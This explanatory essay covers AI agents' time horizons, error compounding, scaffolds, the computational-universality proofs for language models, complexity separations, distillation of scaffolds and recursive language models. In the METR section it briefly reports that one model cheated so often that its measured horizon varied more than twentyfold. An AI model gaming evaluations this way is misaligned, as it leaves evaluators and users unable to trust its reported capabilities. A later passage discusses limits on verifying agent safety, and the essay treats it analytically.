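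Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026) estimates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but steadily harder after that. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

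The other assumption, that mistakes are permanent, is false for many jobs. A coding agent that breaks a test can read the error message and try again. Let *ε* be the chance of a mistake at each step and *r* the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs before they do harm. The chance of a lasting mistake at each step is *ε*(1 − *r*), so for small *ε* the half-life is about 0.69 / (*ε*(1 − *r*)) steps. Repairing nine mistakes in ten lengthens the half-life tenfold, as much as raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, and partly to better reasoning and tool use.

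### From 50 minutes to a working week

METR's later measurements have made the pessimistic form of the argument out of date. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, by November recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

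Under Ord's original formula, a small change in reliability can greatly lengthen the horizon. If the horizon rose from 50 minutes to 40 hours, the chance of failure per minute of human working time fell from about 1.4 per cent to 0.03 per cent. At the old rate, an agent would have finished a 40-hour job about once in 280 trillion attempts.

The exact lengths are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither figure. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed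 the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent.

Scores on tidy, automatically graded tasks also overstate performance at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

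Compounding still matters most for work that needs to be right nearly every time. Under a constant failure rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon can do only about 35 minutes of work with 99 per cent reliability. With Hamilton's curve and *k* = 0.6, this falls to about two minutes. Ord considers all such estimates deeply uncertain, because curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 at 99 per cent reliability.

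### Does the model set the ceiling?

The claim that the model limits what an agent can do could be true whether the agent fails after an hour or works for a month. Agents' gains since 2025 don't count against it, because most of them seem to have come from the models. METR measures each model inside a scaffold, but it found no significant difference when it replaced its own scaffold with commercial ones.

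Accumulated errors limit even the most striking example of what a scaffold can add, the circuit in which every model call acts as a NOR gate. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers this way takes on the order of 10,000 gates. If the model gets each gate right 99.9 per cent of the time, the whole circuit works about once in 20,000 attempts. At 99.99 per cent, it works more than a third of the time. Dividing a job into steps the model can do is therefore not enough if there are so many steps that at least one mistake is almost certain.

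Still, "most of the growth came from models" is a weaker claim than "the model sets the ceiling". The half-life formula multiplies the model's error rate by the share of errors left unrepaired, and it doesn't require the model to make the repairs. A scaffold that repaired nine errors in ten would make the same weights useful for jobs ten times as long, and one that repaired 99 in 100 would make them useful for jobs a hundred times as long. The model sets a ceiling only if something limits the share of errors a scaffold can repair. The most plausible limit is that the system must detect an error before it can repair it, and if the only judge available is the model that made the error, it may make the same one again.

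## What the proofs of computational universality show

The half-life formula assumes that a model sometimes gets a step wrong. But even a model that never made a mistake could compute things in a loop that it couldn't compute alone. Dale Schuurmans, of Google and the University of Alberta, proved this for one language model in January 2023. His proof is the most rigorous evidence that a scaffold can add something, but it shows much less than the word "universal" suggests.

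### A model that reads a limited amount of text

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads symbols one at a time and uses a table to look up its next state from the current state and the symbol. The current state is its only memory, so it fails at some simple tasks once the input is long enough. Suppose an automaton with 1,000 states has to check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. There are 1,001 possible counts of opening brackets from 0 to 1,000, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. If the closing brackets that follow match only one of those two counts, the machine still gives the same result for both, and one result is wrong.

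*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a language model has the same limitation if it is deterministic and reads a bounded amount of text. A model is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output, which engineers can arrange by always taking the most probable next token. With 50,000 different tokens and a limit of 4,096 per input, the number of possible inputs has more than 19,000 digits. That number is still finite, so a finite table could describe everything the model does.

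A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite table too, but it also has an endless tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under its head in the table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move by one cell, and the next state. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine if its description is on the tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, a universal machine can therefore carry out any algorithm. A system that can imitate a universal machine exactly, however much tape it needs, is computationally universal.

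### The model as a processor

Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, to a memory that stores values under names. The memory holds the data and the prompts, and the model serves as the processor. In each cycle, software fetches the prompt stored under the name "op", fills its placeholders with values from memory, and sends the result to the model. It then searches the reply for assignments of new values to names and for instructions to raise or lower a number, and updates the memory accordingly. One of these assignments puts the next cycle's prompt into "op". The loop ends when "op" contains the word "halt".

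Schuurmans restricted the software to pattern matching that a finite automaton could do. If the software could run any program, it would be universal without the model, and the proof would show nothing about the model. With the restriction, the model and the software are both finite, and only the external memory is unlimited.

Schuurmans had the model imitate U₁₅,₂, one of the smallest known universal Turing machines, which Neary and Woods described in 2009. It has 15 states, labelled A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1, so its table has 30 entries. Schuurmans turned the table into 15 instruction prompts, one for each state. Every instruction begins with the same "boot" prompt, a set of 13 worked examples in a terse notation. Each example gives a default result, a condition under which another result replaces it, and the correct final result. The instruction ends with an unfinished example for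 the model to complete.

### One cycle at cell 42

Suppose the machine is in state A with its head at cell 42. The memory holds 42 under the name "i" and the text of instruction A under "op". In plain English, instruction A sets the result to "write 0, move right, go to B", or to "write 1, move right, go to A" if the symbol under the head is 1.

The software looks up "i", finds 42, looks up cell 42, and copies the symbol there into the condition. If the cell contains 0, the condition becomes "0==1", which is false, so the model should return the default result. The software then writes 0 in cell 42, raises "i" to 43 and puts instruction B into "op". If the cell contains 1, the condition becomes "1==1", which is true, so the model should return the other result. The software then writes 1 in cell 42, raises "i" to 43 and leaves the machine in state A.

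The software inserts the symbol before the call, and the model's reply refers to the location only as "i", so the number 42 never reaches the model. The prompts therefore don't get longer or more varied as the head moves along the tape. There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but state F does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans sent all 29 to the model and received the right reply to each.

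The rest of the proof is by induction. If the memory matches the Turing machine's tape, head position and state before a cycle, and the model replies correctly, the memory will still match after the cycle. Because the model is deterministic, a reply that was correct in the check will be correct every time. A finite set of checks therefore covers computations of any length.

Schuurmans reports that the model was brittle even on this small job, and that not every model he tried could do it. Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow "if, then, else", so each instruction states a default and then a single exception. Thirteen of the 29 prompts also end with an exact copy of one of their worked examples, so those prompts already contained the answer.

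### Moving the memory into the text

In the 2023 system, the software did some of the computing, such as the addition needed to move the head from cell 42 to cell 43. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, considered this a weakness and removed the separate memory. They instead used a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963.

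A Lag system has a string of symbols and a fixed list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the matching rule, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. Symbols leave at the front and rejoin at the back, so the string works like a loop of tape.

Take the string a b c\* d, where the star marks the position of a Turing machine's head. At each step the system reads two symbols and copies the first to the end, with a star if the second has one and without a star otherwise:

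| Symbols read | Symbol added at the end | New string |
|---|---|---|
| a b | a | b c\* d a |
| b c\* | b\* | c\* d a b\* |
| c\* d | c | d a b\* c |
| d a | d | a b\* c d |

After four steps the string is back in its original order, and the head has moved one cell to the left.

Moving the head right takes far more steps than moving it left. Each rule changes a symbol according to the one after it, so information about the head's position travels only leftwards. To move the head right, the rules send a fast marker and a slow marker round the whole string until the slow one reaches the cell to the right of the starting point. In the full construction, with a string of *n* symbols, a move left takes 2*n* steps and a move right takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. For 100 symbols, these are 200 and 980,400 steps. Each step is a call to the model, so at one call per second, one move right would take about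 11 days.

A language model can apply the rules if the software changes where it puts the model's output. On each call, the model reads a prompt containing all the rules, followed by the two symbols at the front of the string. The software then adds the model's reply to the far end of the string and moves the reading window along by one symbol. Normally, the software would add each new token directly after the text the model has just read.

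U₁₅,₂ translates into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. All but 16 rules output a single symbol, which replaces the one that drops off the front. The other 16 output two, and without them the string could never grow beyond the length of the input. After some experimentation, Schuurmans and colleagues found one prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

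The text that the model reads and writes now replaces the external memory. Schuurmans and colleagues call the model "unaided", which slightly overstates its independence, because software still moves the window, prepends the rules to it and appends each reply to the end of the string.

### Universal before training

Schuurmans and colleagues ended with a conjecture they called "admittedly extreme", that almost any language model is a universal computer before any training. On this view, training only makes the model's input and output understandable to people. In a talk the next year, *Language Models and Computation* (2025), Schuurmans said that text generation supports universal computation "even without pre-training".

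Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) provided the evidence in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. By then the universal Lag system was down to 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. They gave small networks random weights, froze them, and trained a codebook for each network, with one part to turn symbols into inputs and another to turn outputs back into symbols. They tried three types of network with 30 random starting points each. Once the networks were large enough, every one had a codebook with which it applied all 1,857 rules correctly. They also repeated the proof for trained models with Meta's Llama 4, whose weights anyone can download. Google had retired the version of Gemini used in an earlier proof, so others could no longer check that result.

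The random network does contribute to the computation, because the codebook handles symbols one at a time and only the network can combine two of them. But Lewandowski and colleagues trained the codebook on the full list of rules until the combinations were correct, so crediting the whole computation to an untrained system is misleading.

If random weights are enough for universality, then universality can't explain why one model makes a better agent than another. GPT-4 in a loop and a random network are both universal in this sense, but only GPT-4 could write plausible plans. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the difference to "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. Programmability comes from training, and it matters more than universality for predicting what an agent will do.

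### Is the loop part of the model?

These papers support both sides of the dispute over scaffolds. In the 2023 proof, the model alone is a finite automaton, and adding a memory makes it a universal computer. The loop and the memory enlarge the class of possible computations, so the scaffold literally adds something. Lewandowski and colleagues, however, regard universality as a property of text generation itself. They conclude that for every computable behaviour, some prompt produces it, and that when a model fails to produce it, the fault is in principle in the prompt. If so, a scaffold only exposes capability the model already had.

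The two readings disagree about what counts as the model. Weights alone produce only probabilities for the next token. To get a sentence, software has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the model again. Ordinary text generation is thus already a loop with a memory. Harding and Sharadin's definition leaves the picking of tokens outside the model, so under it anything longer than one token comes from a model with a very small scaffold. If text generation counts as part of the model, that small scaffold is inside the model, and the agent's loop looks like an extension of it, apart from the new information that the agent's tools bring back.

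Even if a suitable prompt always exists, the weights may not already contain the capability. The prompt, or the text that follows it, may have to supply the whole algorithm.

In theory, small changes to the loop can greatly change what the system can compute. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, kept the model fixed and varied only how the software handles text that is too long for the context window. If the software replaces old text with a short summary, the system can do no more than a finite automaton. If it reads from the front and adds one token at a time to the end, as in a Lag system without the 16 special rules, the system's working memory is as long as the input. If the software gives the model a memory it can read and write without limit, the system is universal. Commercial programming agents such as Codex use summaries, but they can also save files.

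Most agents in use today can run programs, and Cui and colleagues point out that software able to run Python is universal whatever model it calls. An agent with a shell would be universal even if its model did nothing useful. The universality of most current agents therefore comes from the computer they run on.

### What universality leaves open

In the proofs for trained models, the model looks up entries in a table already in its prompt. Neary and Woods designed the table, and Schuurmans translated it into prompts. To make the system do something useful, someone would still have to write a program and encode it on the tape. An ordinary table of 30 entries could replace Flan-U-PaLM and would run far faster. The universality result is therefore almost entirely a composed gain, like the circuit of NOR gates.

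The proofs give no reason to think that a scaffold can supply planning ability that a model lacks. If somebody discovers a good general method of planning, a universal machine can run it, but the machine doesn't help anyone discover it. Most general-purpose programming languages are also universal, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, and nobody takes that as evidence that they can plan.

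The difference between finite and universal machines also concerns inputs of unlimited length. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton too. For a job of ordinary size, the number of steps the system needs and whether it gets them right matter more.

The proofs avoid errors by giving the model only inputs that someone has already checked. A working agent receives new files and error messages all the time, so nobody can check its replies in advance, and its mistakes accumulate. Schuurmans himself stresses the gap between universality and competence. IMSI's *Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a mathematics institute's account of one of his talks, gives the example of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. A language model can explain the method fluently, but it will make mistakes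 carrying out the steps itself once the network is large enough.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single model with limited numerical precision is not universal, even if it writes out its reasoning, but that an agent with a memory and a few simple tools can be. They also tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. Each model either answered in one response or worked inside a scaffold that did no arithmetic itself. The scaffold prompted the model to choose the next operation, prompted it again to calculate that operation, and wrote the result back into the expression.

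On expressions with 30 operations, the scaffold raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each additional call was another chance to make a mistake. Across all the expressions, GLM-4.5-Air's mathematical failures fell from 341 to 126, but the answers it lost to wrong formatting or excessive length rose from 11 to 90.

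Universality cannot explain this substantial gain. An expression with 30 operations fits easily into a context window, so the models did not need unlimited memory. They did better because each call involved a smaller task and the software kept an accurate record of what remained. Qiao and colleagues also decided in advance how to divide the work, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for a job like running a company.

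Universality does have one consequence for safety, which is that no method can sort all safe agents from all unsafe ones. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent will do harm, a tester must know whether the first program finishes, and Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. If the agents' memory and running time are limited, a method for sorting them exists, but in general it would take far too long to be usable.

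This limit is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a test that guarantees the safety of every possible agent, but it is not evidence that agents are dangerous. It also applies to ordinary software, which people test and use all the time, and it does not rule out proving that a particular, simple agent is safe. In Franco and Gershenson's example, the danger comes from a harmful program that the agent is already set up to run. Whether a real model would write or choose such a program depends on its training, instructions and tools, which the universality proofs do not cover.

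## Whether a scaffold can compute what its model cannot

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) offers an explanation for why the arithmetic scaffold that Qiao and colleagues tested helped its models, which universality could not explain. The paper proves, assuming a conjecture that most specialists believe, that a scaffold can combine a model's trivial answers into a computation that no model of a certain kind can do in one response, whatever its weights. Gai and colleagues also trained models to imitate scaffolds, to see how much of the gain would move into the weights.

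### A route through six points

The problem in the proof is to decide whether a route leads from one point in a network to another along one-way links. For example, a network might have six points, A to F, with the links A→B, A→C, C→D, D→C, D→E and F→E, and the question might be whether A leads to E.

The scaffold prompts the model only to check single links, such as whether C links to D, which the model can do by reading one entry in a six-by-six table. The scaffold keeps a visited list of every point reached so far and a frontier of the points reached in the latest round. In each round, it has the model check for a link from every frontier point to every unvisited point. It then adds any newly reached points to the visited list and makes them the new frontier. The search ends when a round reaches no new points.

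| Round | Frontier | Not yet visited | Calls to the model | Points found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E, F | 5 | B, C |
| 2 | B, C | D, E, F | 6 | D |
| 3 | D | E, F | 2 | E |
| 4 | E | F | 1 | None |

After 14 calls the visited list contains A, B, C, D and E, so A leads to E but not to F. The list also keeps the scaffold from looping between C and D forever. With *N* points, this method (breadth-first search) needs at most *N*² calls and a few bits of memory per point.

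This is a composed gain. A plain lookup could replace the model here, just as something much simpler could replace it in the circuit of NOR gates. Gai and colleagues intend the network as a simplified picture of reasoning, in which the points are partial solutions and the links are valid next steps. Nobody has a complete table of valid steps for a real mathematical proof, so the scaffold needs a model to propose or judge them.

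### What one pass through a model can compute

Giving the model the whole table and having it answer at once would be simpler, but this is difficult because a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the layers run one after another, and a longer input doesn't add layers.

Following a route link by link takes one step per link, but doubling the distance covered at each step is faster. Once we know which points are within one link of each other, we can find all pairs within two links by looking for a point in between, then all pairs within four, and so on. Six points need three doublings, 1,000 points need ten and a million need 20. The number of doublings grows slowly, but with enough points it will exceed what a network with a fixed number of layers can perform.

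Complexity theorists describe such limits with classes of circuits. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, meaning the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Looking up one entry in a table is in AC⁰. TC⁰ also allows gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, which makes counting possible. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve only TC⁰ problems in a single pass.

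NL contains the problems that a machine can solve if it may guess, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. To find a route, such a machine guesses each link in turn and stores only its current point and the number of links it has followed. If a route exists, some sequence of guesses will find it.

The route problem is also as hard as any in NL, because AC⁰ circuits can translate every other NL problem into it. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the route problem for networks of every size, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't, but nobody had proved this when Gai and colleagues wrote. If the theorists are right, every transformer of the kind described gives a wrong answer for some network.

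Conjectures like this one can turn out to be false. Researchers had derived many results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The refutation does not settle whether TC⁰ contains NL. If TC⁰ does contain NL, the separation between scaffold and model would no longer follow, but the experiments would be unaffected.

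### Why a short chain of thought does not help

The theorem also covers models that write a short chain of thought before answering, with up to *c* log₂ *n* symbols for an input of length *n*, where *c* is any fixed number.

With an alphabet of *k* symbols, there are *k* to the power *c* log₂ *n* possible chains, which equals *n* to the power *c* log₂ *k*, a fixed power of *n*. For example, with a two-symbol alphabet, *c* = 3 and an input of length 1,000, the chain has about 30 symbols and there are about a billion possible chains. A circuit of polynomial size can therefore include a separate part for every possible chain. Each part checks whether the model would write that chain and whether the chain ends in "yes". All the parts work at the same time, so the circuit needs only two extra layers, and the model with its short chain is still in TC⁰.

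The same trick fails for long chains. If a chain can be as long as the input, an input of 1,000 symbols allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible chains, far too many for a circuit of polynomial size.

### Does the proof cover reasoning models?

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the length of its chain of thought. A later paper by Merrill and Sabharwal tightened the result for short chains.

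| Length of the chain for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite automaton can, and possibly more |
| Proportional to *n*² | The route problem, among others |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

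These results assume a slightly idealised transformer. The growth occurs because each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and the text already written serves as memory. A model with a long enough chain can write out the frontier and the visited list itself.

So the theorem does not separate a scaffold from a model that reasons at length. The table for a network of 100 points has 10,000 entries, and log₂ 10,000 is about 13, while reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. The theorem still applies to any model with a fixed output limit, because a large enough *c* covers that limit. But the networks on which such a model must fail could then be far larger than any it will ever receive.

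Even a model that answers at once may handle networks of modest size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, designed a transformer that uses 18 layers for preparation and the final answer, plus two more each time the number of points doubles. That makes 32 layers enough for 128 points and 80 enough for about two billion. But the design also needs *N*³ blank tokens as working space for *N* points, or about 2.1 million for 128 points, and some of its layers read the text in both directions, which ordinary language models cannot do.

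A design like this shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained small transformers on another task that has to be done in sequence, combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects. Each doubling of the list's length required about 4.8 more layers, which fits the theory well. For route-finding itself, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one study in which leading models were almost perfect on small networks and another in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as networks grew.

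Long chains of thought can take a lot of compute. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can carry out a textbook algorithm of *t* steps with a chain of about *t* log² *t* tokens when *t* is at least as large as the input. Earlier constructions needed about *t*². For a million steps, this reduces the chain from a trillion tokens to roughly 400 million, ignoring constant factors. An ordinary program could do the same million steps in a fraction of a second. A scaffold that can hand such work to a program may therefore still use much less compute than a model that could in principle do everything in its own chain.

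Some scaffolds gain much less than breadth-first search does. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves, assuming a related conjecture, that one long chain can solve a network connectivity problem that a majority vote over many short chains cannot. The short chains run separately, so none can build on another's result. A scaffold has to pass results from one call to the next to gain the extra power.

### Training a model to do without its scaffold

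Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another system, the teacher. In the experiments by Gai and colleagues, the teacher was a small model inside a scaffold. The student trained on written records of the teacher's runs and then had to work without the scaffold.

One task was to write strings of 64 brackets of four kinds in which every bracket closes correctly. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, played on a five-by-five grid. The teacher's model and the standard student each had 680,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights.

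One scaffold let the model propose a step and sometimes undid it. If the model's chance of finishing correctly was *V* before the step and *V′* after it, the scaffold undid the step with probability 1 − *V′*/*V*, with a small minimum probability. For example, it undid a step that halved the chance of success about half the time. The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, ran A\*, a standard search method that always extends the position with the lowest estimated total number of moves. The model narrowed the search to two moves from each position.

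Students that learned only from the records did worse than the original model did without a scaffold. Other students started from the original model and trained on a mixture of records and correct solutions. They scored about the same as the original model, well below the teacher. Using 20 times as many records barely changed this, and training for more than twice as long added only a few points.

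Gai and colleagues tried students of 12 sizes, starting at 0.1 million parameters, and larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest outperformed the teacher that undid steps. None matched the A\* teacher, which solved about 99 per cent of the puzzles, but the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as students got larger.

A simpler scaffold was easier to imitate, at least on familiar strings. Whenever a checker reported a mistake, the scaffold deleted the last four brackets and let the model write them again. With a perfect checker, this raised accuracy from 94.7 to 99.6 per cent on familiar strings, which resembled those in training, and from 65.0 to 87.3 per cent on strings with a different mix of brackets. Among students of the same size trained on the teacher's records, the one that did best on familiar strings reached 97.0 per cent on those and 67.7 per cent on the different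 mix, so it learned about half of the first gain and only about an eighth of the second.

Longer chains of written steps helped too. Gai and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts. To work out (3 + 5) × 7, for instance, a model first writes 8 × 7 and then 1, the remainder when 56 is divided by 11. Each problem had 20 steps, and different models learned to write different numbers of them before answering. A scaffold that drew 16 candidates for each step and kept a correct one did well with all of these models. Without the scaffold, accuracy jumped when the chain grew from 18 steps to 19, and models that wrote at least 19 steps did as well as they did with it.

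These experiments measure composed gains together with the effect of outside help given to the teachers. In the arithmetic task, the checker had the correct next step. In one version of the scaffold that undid steps, the teacher estimated *V* by having the model finish the string or puzzle 1,000 times and counting the valid results, but the students' training records came from runs that estimated *V* from a single attempt. The students therefore learned from a weaker teacher than the one they had to match, and they had no checker. The theorem alone can't explain the gaps, because it concerns what happens as problems grow, and these brackets and grids had a fixed size.

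### Competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues repeated the test on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. In the largest version of the scaffold, the model wrote 64 solutions, then combined them four at a time, using 16 calls in the first round, four in the second and one for the final answer. These 85 calls raised accuracy from about 31 per cent to 43.6 per cent. A student model of the same size, trained on records of successful runs, levelled off near 36 per cent. Training more of its weights made little difference, but a student with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the scaffolded model.

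Gai and colleagues conclude that a student may need to be larger than the model inside the scaffold. That may be true, but a 4-billion-parameter model is probably already better at mathematics, so it could have caught up without learning the scaffold's procedure. The experiment also doesn't test a model that reasons at length before it answers, which is the case that matters most today. Qwen3-1.7B can do this, but Gai and colleagues had switched it off.

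Their test of QED-Nano comes closer. This model also has 4 billion parameters, but its developers trained it to write Olympiad proofs, and it could use up to 65,536 tokens per call. Scaffolds that made five to seven calls did not clearly improve its results on 300 problems. A 40-call scaffold did, but the record of one run was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window, so Gai and colleagues could not train a student on it. It seems that small scaffolds add little to a model that already reasons at length, while a much larger one still helps.

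### Learning the rule or a shortcut

A model may learn the wrong procedure even when its chain is long enough to contain the right one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that writes everything in one chain with a model that opens a fresh context for each part of a problem and sends back only the answer. One example is add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result is kept. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. With fresh contexts, the call that squares 4 sees only that subproblem. In a single chain, all the other numbers remain visible, and the model can learn to copy one that usually happens to be right.

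On problems like those in training, the single chain matched the model with separate contexts once it had enough data. On modestly longer records, its accuracy collapsed, while the model with separate contexts stayed accurate. Yang and colleagues prove that the single chain could have represented the correct rule, so it failed because it did not learn that rule. A scaffold can therefore help by keeping some text out of its model's context, even when the model could in theory solve the whole problem without that help.

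The format of the chain also matters. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* trained models to imitate a Turing machine by copying the previous step with one small change. These models could do longer additions and multiplications than any they had trained on. They did so without a scaffold to divide up the work, although a person had to design the format.

### When the input does not fit

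A long chain of thought doesn't help with an input that exceeds the context window, because the chain takes up space in the window too. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that calls in separate contexts can overcome much of this limit. Each call answers one small question, such as what a memory cell contained at step 500, by making further calls about earlier steps. Apart from the problem itself, a call needs only enough space to write down a step number and a position, so a computation of a million steps takes a few dozen extra symbols per context. The system may need a vast number of calls, because it can answer the same question many times. Each call also needs room for whatever part of the input it uses.

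*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a practical scaffold built on this idea. The scaffold stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the prompt's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to search or split the text. This code can call a language model on any piece, thousands of times in a loop if necessary. The scaffold shows the model only a short extract of what the code prints, which keeps the main context small. The run ends when the code stores an answer in a designated variable.

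Zhang and colleagues tested the scaffold with GPT-5, whose context window held 272,000 tokens. In one test, the answers were scattered through 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. In another, the text had only 32,000 tokens, but the model had to compare nearly every pair of entries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first test and, for the second, a score out of 100 that penalises wrong and missing items.

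| System | 1,000 documents | Pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (too long to read) | 0.1 |
| Summarising the text whenever the window fills | 70.5 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a programming agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive scaffold, no calls on pieces of the text | 88.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive scaffold, one level of calls | 91.3 | 58.0 |
| Recursive scaffold, up to three levels of calls | 92.0 | 76.0 |

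For the documents task, nearly all the gain came from keeping the text outside the context window and searching it with code. An ordinary programming agent did just as well once the text was in a file. For the pairs task, where the text fitted easily into GPT-5's window, the model calls on pieces of text mattered more. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so the theorem by Gai and colleagues does not apply to it in practice, yet it failed almost completely at the pairs task without a scaffold.

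The scaffold supplied the Python session and the means of making calls, but GPT-5 wrote the programs that used them. Qwen3-Coder, an openly available model, scored only 23.1 on the pairs with one level of calls, and further levels lowered its score because it often made coding errors. Training could improve this skill. After Zhang and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of such runs, its scores inside the scaffold rose by a median of 28 per cent, even though the examples came from unrelated tasks.

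Dividing a problem into parts was sometimes the hardest step. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent in the scaffold, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 per cent to 5.6. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 per cent and the overall score to 65.6.

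## Whether a scaffold can correct its model's errors

Dividing a job into parts also gives a scaffold places to catch mistakes before they spread. It can run tests, send work to a checking program, go back a step after an error, or repeat a step and choose the result by vote. These methods make million-step jobs feasible on some tasks, but achieve little on others because no part of the system can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

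### Votes, checks and retries

Suppose a model chooses between two answers at each step, gets 1 per cent of steps wrong, and makes its errors independently. If the scaffold runs each step three times and keeps the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two tries are wrong. The chance of a step failing is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. A job of 100 steps succeeds about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent without voting.

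A checker that recognises correct work is more powerful than a vote, because it needs only one correct attempt. The table shows the percentage chance of ending a step with the right answer.

| One try | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Perfect checker, up to 3 tries | Perfect checker, up to 9 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99.97 | Over 99.99 | Over 99.99 | Over 99.99 |
| 90 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | Over 99.99 |
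| 60 | 64.8 | 73.3 | 93.6 | 99.97 |
| 40 | 35.2 | 26.7 | 78.4 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 61.3 |

When a question has only two possible answers, voting lowers accuracy if the model is right less than half the time, because each extra vote brings the result closer to the model's usual answer. When there are many possible wrong answers, voting can still help below 50 per cent, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

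Real checkers also make mistakes, and these matter most when the model is weak. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and a tenth of the faulty ones. If the model writes a correct program one time in ten, the tests will pass 10 correct programs and 9 faulty ones out of every 100 it writes. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, only about one in a thousand of the programs that pass will be faulty.

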